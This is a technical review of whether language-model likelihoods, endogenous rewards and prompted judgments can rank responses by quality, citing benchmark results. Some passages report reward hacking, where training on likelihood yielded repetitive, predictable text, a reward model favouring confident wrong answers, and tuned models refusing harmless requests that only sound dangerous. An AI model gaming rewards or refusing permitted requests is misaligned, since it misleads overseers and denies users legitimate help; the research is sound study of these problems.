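Suppose the second model is the reference, the first is its tuned version, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Tuning has narrowed A's lead from 34 to 30, as the formula gives when about 60% of raters prefer B. Yet A is still about ten trillion times as likely as B. About 97% of raters would have to prefer B for it to become the likelier response. The log-ratio recovers the raters' preference because it subtracts the lead that A had before tuning. Chen and colleagues nevertheless consider the likelihood ranking more important in practice, because a chatbot generates text from its own probabilities, not from a ratio.

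### What the error bound guarantees

Li and colleagues also limit how far the endogenous reward can be from the truth. Let $r^*$ be the reward that the writers were pursuing, $\pi^E$ the distribution of text they produced, and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. The largest error in any next-token log-probability is

$$\varepsilon = \max_{s,a} \big|\log \pi^E(a \mid s) - \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big|.$$

Then, for two responses of at most $H$ tokens, the preference probabilities under the true and recovered rewards satisfy

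$$\big|P_{r^*}(y_1 \succ y_2) - P_{\hat r}(y_1 \succ y_2)\big| \le \frac{\alpha H}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

The log-probability of a response can be wrong by at most $H\varepsilon$, so the difference between two responses' log-probabilities can be wrong by at most $2H\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $\alpha$ bounds the error in the reward difference at $2\alpha H\varepsilon$. The Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of at most one quarter, so the preference probability can be wrong by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$.

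The guarantee is weak for responses of realistic length. With $\alpha = 1$, a length of 100 tokens and errors of up to about 1% in each token's probability, the bound is 0.5. A response that 80% of people would prefer could then get a predicted share of about 35% and be ranked below the alternative. Keeping the error below five percentage points would require every token's probability to be accurate to within about 0.1%, even for rare tokens. Actual errors may be far smaller than the bound because some token errors cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

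Better prediction would shrink the bound, but the result would still assume that the writers chose text according to the reward of interest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for the result. The first is that each choice of token leads to a definite next state, which is true by construction because the next state is the old text plus the new token. The second is that the training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations.

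Most web text fails that second condition if "optimal" means accurate and helpful. The theorem applies to such text only if $r^*$ is defined as whatever reward would make the existing text optimal. For a fixed prompt, that reward is $\alpha \log \pi^E(y \mid x)$ plus a constant. The "true reward" then measures how often people write each response, and the theorem guarantees only that a good predictor of text encodes how common each response is.

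### Why frequency is not quality

Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A language model should learn about it but not assert it half the time. Suppose that 60% of the people who answer a question repeat a mistake and 40% answer correctly, and that everyone who gives the same answer words it identically. A perfect predictor gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the endogenous reward favours the mistake by $\alpha \log 1.5$, or about $0.41\alpha$. More training text of the same kind would only bring a model's probabilities closer to these proportions.

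The ranking can fail even when most writers are right, because likelihood is assigned to each exact wording rather than to its meaning. Suppose 80% of answers are correct but spread evenly over 100 different wordings, while 10% repeat the same incorrect slogan. Each correct wording then has a probability of 0.8%, so the slogan is more than twelve times as likely as any of them.

Frequency is a better guide to correctness when people make different mistakes. If 40% of people get a multiplication right and the other 60% are split evenly among 20 wrong answers, the correct answer is the most common by a wide margin. Likelihood should therefore rank responses relatively well when errors vary, but badly when many people make the same error.

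Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *LC-ERD*, arguing that the endogenous reward mainly measures statistical likelihood and does not detect whether a chain of reasoning holds together. They call this "mimetic bias". In their experiments, training a 72-billion-parameter model with the endogenous reward raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 46.2% to 53.9%, while their own method reached 65.2%. But their method also keeps only sampled solutions that pass a check on the final result, which gives it information that likelihood alone lacks. The comparison therefore shows that the endogenous reward can be improved on, but it is weaker evidence that mimetic bias is the reason.

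Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own endogenous reward could amplify biases from its training text and reward factually wrong or harmful output. They suggest occasional correction by people or fixed rules.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem that supports training on the endogenous reward. If the writers were optimal, a model that imitates them can fall short of them by an amount that grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, while for a model trained to maximise the endogenous reward the limit grows only with $H\varepsilon$. However, the total endogenous reward is log-likelihood plus a constant, so a model that maximised it perfectly would always give the single most likely response. That response would be the best one if the writers were pursuing quality. Otherwise it would be the most typical one, and it might be very short, because shorter responses tend to have higher likelihoods.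 Li and colleagues add that repeating the procedure would achieve nothing, since the new model is already optimal for that reward.

Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short responses but favors repetitive text, in which each token is easy to predict from the ones before it. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded average likelihood directly. This encouraged repeated phrases and other highly predictable text, which raised the likelihood without improving the responses.

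The same study suggests that likelihood carries some information about quality, within limits. Yoon and colleagues trained models to satisfy checkable constraints, such as including exactly five numbers in a response. When they rewarded only meeting the constraints, average quality across five model set-ups fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and the responses became less likely given the request without its constraint. They then added a bonus for likelihood, but gave no reward at all if a response was likelier than the model's ordinary answer to the request. With this reward, quality did not fall, averaging 4.59. A very unlikely response may be ignoring the question, so low likelihood can help identify poor responses. Above the likelihood of an ordinary answer, higher likelihood no longer indicated better quality. However, these models had already been tuned as assistants, so their ordinary answers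 were probably better than a base model's.

### Why it may help to ask for a good answer

Web text comes from many kinds of writers, and a base model's predictions depend on which kind the prompt suggests. A prompt that describes the answer as the work of a careful specialist should shift those predictions towards text that specialists write. The derivation of the endogenous reward applies to any prompt, so the reward recovered with this one would reflect specialists' habits. The assumption that the writers were pursuing accuracy is also more plausible for careful specialists than for web writers in general.

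Bayes' rule shows what the extra words contribute. Yoon and colleagues use it to separate a request $x$ from a constraint $c$, but $c$ can equally be a description of a good answer:

$$\log p(y \mid x,c) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(c \mid y,x) - \log p(c \mid x).$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary likelihood of the response. The second measures how well the response fits the description, and the last is the same for all responses.

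In the earlier example, 60% of people get the question wrong. If a note saying that a specialist wrote the answer accompanies 30% of the correct answers and 5% of the mistaken ones, then 80% of the answers with the note are correct, and likelihood under the new prompt ranks the correct answer first. But if the note accompanies 25% of the mistaken answers, only about 44% of the answers with the note are correct, and the mistake remains likelier.

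Subtracting the log-likelihood without the note solves this second case. The difference is $\log p(c \mid y,x)$ plus a constant, and it is higher for the correct answer because 30% is more than 25%. The log-ratio between the two prompts thus removes the effect of the mistake's popularity and keeps the association between the answer and the description. This is the main theoretical reason to expect the log-ratio to rank responses better than the likelihood under either prompt alone.

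The association still comes from the training text. If people who sell a false remedy call themselves specialists more often than real doctors do, the subtraction will favour the sellers' answers. A base model may also not associate the description with the answer, in which case both prompts give nearly the same probabilities and the difference between them is mostly noise.

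## Ranking by likelihood alone

If a response's likelihood mainly reflects how common such text is, ranking by likelihood should work well only when the better response is also the more typical one. Measurements broadly fit this. The same base model can rank more than 90% of pairs correctly on one dataset and fewer than half on another.

### Base models on preference datasets

Chen and colleagues ran an early systematic test in 2024. They sampled 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets and computed each response's probability under more than a dozen openly available models. Seven of these were base models: GPT-2, two Pythia models, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma. The table shows the lowest and highest pairwise accuracy among these seven.

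| Dataset | Log-probability averaged per token | Log-probability summed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data, test set | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, without ties | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 40.6–44.9% | 23.5–24.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training set | 56.3–58.1% | 35.1–35.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 81.5–93.6% | 65.9–78.2% |

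On Anthropic's data, averaged likelihood did no better than guessing. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so even the best score, Mistral's 52.9%, is consistent with 50%. Noisy labels can't explain the failure, because a trained reward model has reached 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Model size didn't help much either, since GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, scored 49.9%.

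By contrast, even GPT-2 ranked 81.5% of the pairs correctly on the synthetic dataset, where language models wrote both responses in each pair. The dataset's name refers to GPT-J, an early open model. If GPT-J wrote the losing responses and a stronger model wrote the winners, likelihood could rank many pairs correctly just because the winners were more fluent.

Stanford Human Preferences consists of pairs of Reddit comments, and the winner in each pair is the comment that was posted later but got more upvotes. When the seven models ranked by averaged likelihood, they scored 12 to 16 points higher on the training sample than on the test sample. The choice of pairs therefore affected the results much more than the choice of model.

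On another dataset, UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues checked whether each model put four responses in exactly the right order. A random order would be right once in 24 tries, or 4.2% of the time. The base models were right 2.1 to 2.7% of the time with averaged likelihood and less often with summed likelihood.

On AlpacaFarm, four models tuned with DPO or RLHF ranked responses about as accurately as the base models, scoring 53 to 54% with averaged likelihood and 40 to 42% with summed likelihood. DPO seldom corrects a ranking that the starting model has wrong. Chen and colleagues also trained several base models on the winning responses alone, which did not raise accuracy much. They did not find this surprising, since such training doesn't show a model how the winning responses compare with the losing ones.

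### How length pushes accuracy below chance

Summed likelihood scored below 50% on all the human preference data in the table, probably because people usually prefer the longer response, while summed likelihood favours the shorter one. For example, if a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, a 130-token response ranks above it only if its average is above about −1.15, so its tokens must be considerably easier to predict.

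If the preferred response is longer in 60% of a dataset's pairs, always picking the shorter response would score 40%. On AlpacaFarm, all seven base models score within about two points of 40% when ranking by summed log-likelihood, which is consistent with length deciding most of the rankings.

On the test set of Stanford Human Preferences, summed likelihood ranked the winning comment first only about 24% of the time. Picking the less likely comment would therefore have been right about 76% of the time. Longer comments tend to have lower summed likelihood and probably attract more upvotes, so this result is not evidence that the models could judge quality.

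Averaging likelihood per token removes most of this length penalty. On Anthropic's data and AlpacaFarm, it raised accuracy only to about 50%, which is chance, so likelihood carried little information about which response people preferred once length no longer dominated the ranking.

### Better results on RM-Bench

Li and colleagues obtained much higher scores with the endogenous reward, which they compute from a model's next-token scores. They tested it on RM-Bench using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The table compares it with the trained reward model Skywork-Reward and with a verifier made by prompting the same Qwen model to judge whether a response is good and using the probability of "yes" as the score.

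| | Endogenous reward | Skywork-Reward | Prompted verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7% | 69.5% | 60.1% |
| Mathematics | 56.7% | 60.6% | 58.5% |
| Code | 53.2% | 54.5% | 36.8% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 95.7% | 86.4% |
| Easy | 86.9% | 89.0% | 70.7% |
| Normal | 74.4% | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| Hard | 49.4% | 46.6% | 57.8% |
| Reported average | 70.2% | 70.1% | 64.6% |

The endogenous reward's 0.1-point lead over Skywork-Reward is negligible on a benchmark with 1,327 prompts, according to the count in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). The averages may also not be fully comparable. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the official scoring gives the four subject areas equal weight. With equal weights, the endogenous reward would average 71.5%, the verifier 60.5%, and Skywork-Reward still 70.1%. Either way, the endogenous reward matched a leading reward model from 2024 without using a trained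 reward model itself.

Despite the match, results differed greatly between subjects. The endogenous reward did very well on chat but only slightly better than guessing on mathematics and code. In those two subjects, the same model wrote both responses and the losing one contains an error, so the two may look equally typical. The token weighting may make the problem worse, because on RM-Bench a mistake in the 200th token of a solution has only 3% of the weight of the first token. But the trained reward model did little better, so the weighting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

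Style strongly affects the endogenous reward's accuracy. It was right in 86.9% of the Easy comparisons, where the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, but in only 49.4% of the Hard ones, where the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. The prompted verifier's accuracy differed much less between Easy and Hard, and it beat the endogenous reward by more than eight points on the Hard comparisons. Much of the endogenous reward's overall advantage over the verifier therefore comes from the Easy comparisons.

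Summed likelihood would do the opposite, since it tends to favour the shorter, plainer response. The endogenous reward gives later tokens little weight, which removes most of the penalty for length. The first few dozen tokens then matter most, and a chat model that usually writes detailed, formatted answers probably assigns higher likelihood to the openings of such answers.

### Why the two sets of results differ

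The two studies shared no models and used different prompts, scoring methods and data. Instruction tuning alone can't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues' tuned models did about as badly as their base models on human preferences.

The most important difference is probably the type of response pair. Human preference datasets often pair two plausible answers, and the label depends on the rater's taste. RM-Bench contains many pairs in which one response is plainly wrong or harmful. Li and colleagues found that the endogenous reward averaged only 59.3% on Multifaceted-Bench, which tests a wide range of individual preferences. It scored 55.0% on the portion named after UltraFeedback, close to the figures that Chen and colleagues found for human preferences.

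A more recent test also suggests that likelihood works better when one response has a clear fault. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to rank 799 pairs of harmful and harmless responses written by Claude, Anthropic's model. Averaged likelihood ranked the harmless response first in about 75% of pairs. Even though the pairs were clearly labelled, the share was 87% for financial topics but only 53% for relationships.

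Both that model and the Qwen model tested on RM-Bench had already been instruction-tuned. Tuning usually makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, so high accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence about pretraining. The same applies to the 91.2% on RM-Bench's safety pairs, particularly because a refusal is usually obvious from its first few words, which account for most of the score.

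*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) lists the most likely next tokens for language models, including newer base models, after a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Words such as "The" and "A" ranked high on many of the lists, presumably because they can begin so many sentences. Among more meaningful words, "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked near the top for base models but not for tuned Gemma models or the reward models in the study.

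The scoring method may also account for some of the gap. Li and colleagues weighted tokens differently on Multifaceted-Bench than on RM-Bench. On Multifaceted-Bench, the weights fell by 5% per token with no minimum, so the first 50 tokens of a long response carry about 92% of the total weight. If they chose these settings by comparing accuracies, information from the preference labels leaked into the scoring method.

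### Changing the system prompt

A likelihood ranking also depends on the text that comes before the response. Li and colleagues tested this with preference data from four fields: academia, business, literature and art, and entertainment. Before computing the endogenous reward, they gave the model a system prompt (an opening instruction that sets its role) for one of the fields. They tried each prompt on all four sets of response pairs.

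Each prompt did best on its own field. The academic prompt ranked 76.9% of the academic pairs correctly, and the entertainment prompt 30.4%. On the entertainment pairs, the entertainment prompt scored 72.1% and the academic prompt 52.6%. Across the four fields, accuracy averaged 70.3% when the prompt matched the pairs' field and 46.1% when it didn't.

The scores far below 50% show that some prompts reversed many of the rankings. A fixed sense of quality would have given similar rankings under every prompt. The result fits the weighting account, except that a short instruction shifted the weights, rather than training on labels.

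The test may be easier than it looks. The system prompts came from the paper that introduced the dataset. If the responses were generated with the same prompts, a high score would mean only that the model could match a response to the instruction that produced it. The model was also instruction-tuned, which teaches models to follow system prompts, so a base model might respond less to them.

### Confidence in the final answer

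A solution to a mathematics problem contains many tokens that have little to do with whether it is correct. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, therefore averaged the probabilities of only the tokens in the final answer, given the preceding reasoning. They compared this *confidence* score with three other methods, all using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In the first test, RewardMATH, a method must pick the one correct solution out of ten. In the second, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each method picked one solution per problem.

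| Method | RewardMATH (guessing: 10%) | Best of 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged likelihood of the whole solution | 2.1% | 55.8% |
| Prompted score out of five | 13.3% | 64.0% |
| Prompted yes-or-no verdict | 16.6% | 67.4% |
| Confidence in the final answer | 27.1% | 72.2% |

Ranking by the likelihood of the whole solution did far worse than guessing on RewardMATH. Several trained reward models also scored below 10%, so the correct solutions may share a stylistic feature that counts against them. In the second test, choosing the solution with the highest averaged likelihood gave 55.8% correct answers, while the same model scored 71.2% when it simply answered the questions. Style differences between authors can't explain this result, because one model wrote all the solutions.

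Confidence in the final answer was much better at picking out correct solutions, although its 72.2% was barely above the model's ordinary score. A simple vote, which takes the most common final answer among the 16 solutions, scored 78.2%, higher than any of the four methods. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this only to 79.2%. Voting combines the different ways of reaching the same answer, whereas likelihood scores each exact wording separately. The distribution of answers therefore contained information about correctness that the likelihood of a single solution did not capture.

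Ranking by confidence was also more accurate with stronger models. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model reached 40.2% on RewardMATH, compared with 37.3% for the best trained reward model tested. Across eight models, the correlation between mathematical ability and confidence-based accuracy was 0.83. This suggests that the method depends largely on a model's ability to solve the problem, which may not help when a prompt has no single correct answer.

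*ConfClip* (2025) argues against using final-answer probability, even in mathematics. In a long chain of reasoning, the answer is often settled well before the model states it, so the final tokens are easy to predict whether the reasoning was right or wrong. *ConfClip* instead uses the averaged likelihood of the whole response. This does not necessarily contradict Du and colleagues' poor results for that measure, because *ConfClip* uses it only to adjust the size of a reward that already depends on checking the answer.

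### Training on confidence, in mathematics and beyond

A score can be useful for training even if it ranks individual responses imperfectly. Li and colleagues used the endogenous reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and its average across five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better mathematics. In their example, the original model drifted into writing Python code and made up the code's output, while the trained model gave a clear solution, so some of the gain may have come from keeping to the task. Researchers also suspect contamination in the training data of the Qwen 2.5 family, which includes this model.

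Making good answers more probable also doesn't ensure that a model will produce them. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways of using probabilities as a training reward. Rewarding log-probability greatly improved the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, but the models often did worse than the baseline when they generated answers.

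The best evidence outside mathematics comes from Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), who applied the idea to open-ended writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on high-quality examples, then rewarded the model for writing text to which this trained version assigned high probability. Eight of nine writing scores improved. The score on a test of long-form writing, for example, rose from 83.1 to 84.5. The ninth score, on a test of creative and narrative writing, fell from 85.8 to 84.7.

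These gains don't show that the original model's likelihood measured writing quality, because the reward came from a model trained to imitate high-quality examples that someone had already selected. All the writing scores also came from other language models, so the results depend on which writing those models score highly.

But the training also made the model increasingly favour predictable phrases, and its writing became less varied, an effect that Wang and colleagues call "triviality bias". To see whether likelihood could identify good writing within a text, they asked three language models to pick out exceptionally good sentences from 10,000 outputs. These sentences were, if anything, slightly less likely than the rest, with an average log-probability of −1.11 per token against −1.08.

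## Asking the model which response is better

A response's likelihood mostly reflects how typical its wording is. To judge quality, a researcher can instead ask the model which response is better, as they would ask a human rater. If this *prompted judgment* is poor, the model may lack the concept of quality, or it may have been unable to answer the question.

### Three formats

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of judging. The model chooses between two responses in pairwise judging, assesses one at a time in pointwise judging, and ranks several in listwise judging. Tests of ranking mostly use a pairwise choice or one of two pointwise formats.

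To have a model choose between two responses, the researcher writes a prompt that contains the user's request and the responses, labelled A and B, and ends just before the model's choice. The researcher then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, or lets the model write its choice.

In the simplest pointwise format, the model writes a score from 1 to 5 for each response, and the higher score wins.

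The other pointwise format is a yes-or-no question about one response, such as whether a program is correct. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, used the probability of "Yes" as the score, rescaled so that "Yes" and "No" add up to 1:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}.$$

In one example, a correct program for the Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67, and a version with an extra line that returned 2 instead of 1 for the second number scored 0.35. The extra line makes the program return 34 for the eighth number, although the request gives the correct value, 21. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". This score always ranks responses in the same order as the score in the example, since both depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

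### Position bias and tied scores

Pairwise judges often have a position bias, favouring the first or the second response regardless of content. Suppose response X is better than response Y, and a judge gives the first response a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and a 70% chance when Y comes first. The judge picks the first response in both orders. But X gets 90% in one order and 30% in the other, an average of 60%, so averaging over both orders ranks X above Y. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which re-examines whether judges favour their own answers, uses this correction.

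The correction works because the bias has the same sign in both orders. If position adds $b$ to the log-odds of choosing the first response and the difference in quality adds $d$, the log-odds are $b+d$ when the better response comes first and $b-d$ when it comes second. Half the difference between these two values is $d$. Shuffling the order is less effective. It stops the bias from systematically favouring the labelled winner, but the judge in the example would still score only about 50%.

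Pairwise judging can also be slow. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward for each response was its average win rate against all the others in its group. Training a chatbot this way took roughly six times as long as training it with a pointwise judge.

Pointwise scores avoid position bias, but whole-number scores often produce ties. Garg and colleagues tested eight small instruction-tuned models on RewardBench. The models' average accuracy ranged from 17.4% to 49.8% with scores out of five, and from 59.9% to 78.1% when the score was the probability of "Yes". With scores out of five, the models often gave both responses the same score, which counts as a failure if the winner must score strictly higher, so the low figures don't mean that they preferred the worse responses. For example, a judge that ties on 60% of pairs and ranks three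 quarters of the rest correctly has an accuracy of 30%. Breaking its ties at random would raise this to 60%. One tuned Mistral model scored 1.6% on code, which is hard to explain unless nearly every pair tied.

Garg and colleagues also compared all three formats on GPT-4o-mini, a tuned OpenAI model. They took the pairwise results from RewardBench's published scores.

| | Score out of five | Probability of "Yes" | Choice between two |
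|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 62.6% | 83.7% | 77.6% |
| Code | 62.8% | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Mathematics | 34.9% | 59.5% | 73.4% |
| Safety | 57.1% | 91.7% | 78.4% |
| Average | 54.4% | 82.6% | 80.9% |

The same model's average score varied by 28 points depending on the format, so a low score in one format is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. No format was best throughout. The pairwise choice did much better on mathematics, perhaps because seeing two solutions side by side makes it easier to notice where they differ.

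### Early tests at Anthropic

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote about 200 comparisons, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. They tested seven base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, pretrained on web pages, books, code and other ordinary text. The models predate the wide use of chatbots, so their training text probably contained few chatbot transcripts.

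The researchers did not ask these models which response was better. They scored each response $a$ to a query $q$ by

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)},$$

which is a log-ratio score, not a prompted judgment. The denominator is the probability of the response without the query. Larger models ranked the responses more accurately. Accuracy rose further when the researchers put a 4,600-word prompt before each query, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

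None of those conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the prompt also improved the rankings on harmlessness. The base models had apparently learned from ordinary text that a helpful, polite character would also avoid doing harm. This fits the selection account, since the models could not have learned about refusing directly from the examples. But Anthropic staff wrote both the conversations and the comparisons, so both may reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

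The models did best on the honesty comparisons. Askell and colleagues found this ironic, because the same models often made things up in conversation. It is an early example of a model ranking responses well on a quality that its own responses don't reliably show.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) ran the first large test in which they asked the model which response was better. Their method trains a chatbot to be harmless using a model's own judgments, guided by a short list of written principles. To check whether models could judge well enough, they turned 221 of the earlier comparisons into multiple-choice questions. By then, models could get well over 90% of these right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Most of the new questions tested subtle points about harm, and in some the worse response was evasive.

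Accuracy across all 438 questions rose with model size, but reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels still did better. Letting the judge write out its reasoning before answering narrowed the gap considerably for the larger models, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. The researchers concluded from the trend that judges with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with trained reward models.

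Some of these judges had already been trained on preference labels. The paper describes the multiple-choice judges as pretrained models in one place, but elsewhere says they were either pretrained models or chatbots trained by RLHF to be helpful. When the researchers later produced training labels, they used a pretrained model for direct answers and the RLHF-trained chatbot for written reasoning, because the chatbot usually reasoned better. The benefit of written reasoning may therefore depend partly on human preference labels for helpfulness.

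The direct answers are better evidence about base models. Their probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. This suggests that the model could connect the question to the quality being judged, since otherwise we would not expect it to be right more often when it was more confident. But the prompts for producing labels also included several solved examples, which showed the model how to answer and gave it a small amount of preference information.

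When the model reasoned in writing first, it usually stated which option was better before giving its final answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Training on these values made the chatbot's responses more extreme, and limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. Reasoning can thus make a judge more accurate while removing information about how close the comparison was.

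Some of the gap between base models and trained reward models was already visible earlier in 2022, when Bai and colleagues reported 86% accuracy for their best reward model on the original comparisons. Base models scored by probability did far worse, and people averaged 75% on the same data. The reward model still made three confident mistakes, all about honesty. In the worst, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a detailed answer containing errors, such as a total of 270 electors instead of 538, far above one that admitted ignorance. Preference training had improved the rankings overall, but it had not made the model favor accuracy over apparent helpfulness.

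### Base and tuned models on RewardBench

Garg and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The table shows pairwise accuracy for three model families when responses are judged by the probability of "Yes", with the base version listed first. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward, a trained reward model.

| RewardBench pairs | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Skywork-Reward |
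|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 53.7% → 77.4% | 67.1% → 76.2% | 89.0% → 89.0% | 93.3% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 25% → 91% | 45% → 86% | 74% → 96% | 92% |
| Answering requests that only sound dangerous | 50.0% → 58.8% | 72.4% → 63.2% | 90.4% → 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Easy chat | 56.2% → 24.2% | 20.0% → 42.4% | 46.7% → 80.3% | 92.9% |
| Mathematics | 77.2% → 55.0% | 98.0% → 96.2% | 68.5% → 56.2% | 95.8% |

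The code results are the best evidence here that a base model can judge quality. Tuning did not improve Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on Python, and the trained reward model was only 4.3 points ahead. Across all six programming languages in the benchmark, the base version averaged 85.8%, the tuned version 83.1% and the reward model 92.1%. But Llama 3 8B's base version scored close to chance, so the ability depended heavily on the model.

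Qwen's score may overstate how well it judges code. The coding problems come from HumanEval, a public test from 2021, and Qwen 2.5's training data is suspected of contamination. A model that had seen the standard solutions could recognise a correct program without checking it. On RM-Bench, where a newer model wrote both programs, Qwen2.5 7B scored only 55.4% before tuning and 57.3% after it. But the reward model scored only 51.6% there, so those pairs may simply be harder.

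The largest change is in refusals, where tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 25% to 91%. The base model could already tell refusals from answers that complied, because 25% on 100 pairs is too low to be the result of guessing. It usually gave a higher probability of "Yes" to the answers that complied, possibly because it was rating whether the response suited the request. The gain therefore may not mean that tuning taught it that dangerous requests deserve a refusal.

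Some of the rise from 25% to 91% on the safety questions may come from better reading of the question. Both versions of the question called the response a "refusal response" and asked whether the refusal was appropriate. In pairs where the right response is a refusal, a tuned model that reads carefully could answer "No" to the other response because it isn't a refusal, without considering whether it is harmful.

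After tuning, Mistral and Qwen were more accurate at preferring a refusal when the request was dangerous, but less accurate at preferring an answer when a harmless request sounded dangerous. Tuning may have increased the weight these models give to caution, as the weighting account would predict. The safety questions could also have produced this pattern if they described the response as a refusal even when the right response was to answer.

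The method can fail even on the easy chat pairs. The tuned Llama 3 8B picked the response written by the much weaker model in about three quarters of them, so its probability of "Yes" must have depended on something other than quality.

### What the mathematics scores measure

The six base models in the study scored between 23.5% (Llama 3.2 1B) and 98.2% (Llama 3.2 3B) on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The larger Llama 3 8B scored 77.2%, and the trained reward model scored 95.8%. These scores probably don't measure mathematical judgment, since that would mean a base model with 3 billion parameters had better judgment than a trained reward model more than twice its size.

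Authorship is a more plausible explanation, since people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the incorrect ones. A model would score very high if its probability of "Yes" rose for human-sounding text, and very low if it fell. RM-Bench's mathematics pairs help test this explanation, because GPT-4o wrote both solutions in each pair. The same six base models all scored between 45.5% and 52.6% on those pairs, close to guessing.

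Garg and colleagues also tested the tuned Qwen2.5 7B with questions intended for other subjects. On mathematics, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 21.5%, well below chance, so changing the question reversed many of its rankings. On safety, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 57.9%. On code, it barely changed, from 83.1% to 81.0%. The probability of "Yes" after a program apparently reflected something that didn't depend on being asked about code, such as whether the program was correct or looked familiar.

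The choice of questions also leaked label information. The researchers had GPT write a pool of questions, tried them on 50 labelled RewardBench examples per category, and kept the question with the highest accuracy. Fifty examples are enough to find a wording under which a strong cue such as authorship favours the right answers, though a reward model is trained on far more. If one wording scores 88% and another 23%, a handful of examples will usually show which is better.

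The question was chosen using the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. With that question, the tuned version scored 88.1% on mathematics and the base version scored 23.5%. The comparison between base and tuned models is uneven because the question suited one of the tuned models. Base models might have done better with questions selected for them, although selecting those questions would still have used labels.

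These problems matter less when the goal is only to train a better chatbot. Garg and colleagues had the tuned Mistral 7B write four responses to each of about 4,000 prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer the response with the highest probability of "Yes" over the one with the lowest. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 68.0% to 78.2%, compared with 77.4% when Skywork-Reward chose the pairs. Its average across five tests, however, rose only from 53.5% to 54.4%. The model was already instruction-tuned when it judged the responses, so the result does not show how well training on a base model's judgments would work.

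### A missing concept or a missing answer

Wen and colleagues obtained much worse results from base models, which had received no training after pretraining. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to check solutions to school mathematics problems. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to judge claims from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and to compare pairs of responses from the Alpaca dataset. For Alpaca, the prompt contained the two responses and a claim that Response A was "more helpful and harmless than Response B", which the model had to label as true or false. Without solved examples, accuracy on the three datasets was often no better than guessing.

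A poor prompt is not an obvious explanation. Wen and colleagues used a prompt from Askell and colleagues that makes a base model act like an assistant. Wen and colleagues describe it as highly optimised, but Askell and colleagues say that two of them wrote it without careful design. Either way, a prompt that produces good conversation may not be the best one for getting the model to judge responses.

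The format may explain part of the difference from Garg and colleagues' results. A base model might give "True" a probability of 80% after correct claims and 70% after false ones. If the researcher takes the more probable word as the verdict, every claim is labeled true and the model scores 50% on a balanced test. If the researcher compares the two probabilities, the correct claim always ranks higher. Garg and colleagues compared probabilities, which cancels any general tendency to answer "Yes", whereas taking a true-or-false verdict on each claim does not.

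The evidence that the 70-billion-parameter model had the relevant concept is better for TruthfulQA. The model reached about 91% there after Internal Coherence Maximization, which trains it on labels it generates itself. It received no outside labels for which claims were true, so it must already have represented something close to truth. Wen and colleagues suggest that without examples the model lacks the context to understand the task. On Alpaca the same procedure reached only 68%, so the case for a hidden concept of helpfulness and harmlessness is weaker, though noisy labels may limit that score.

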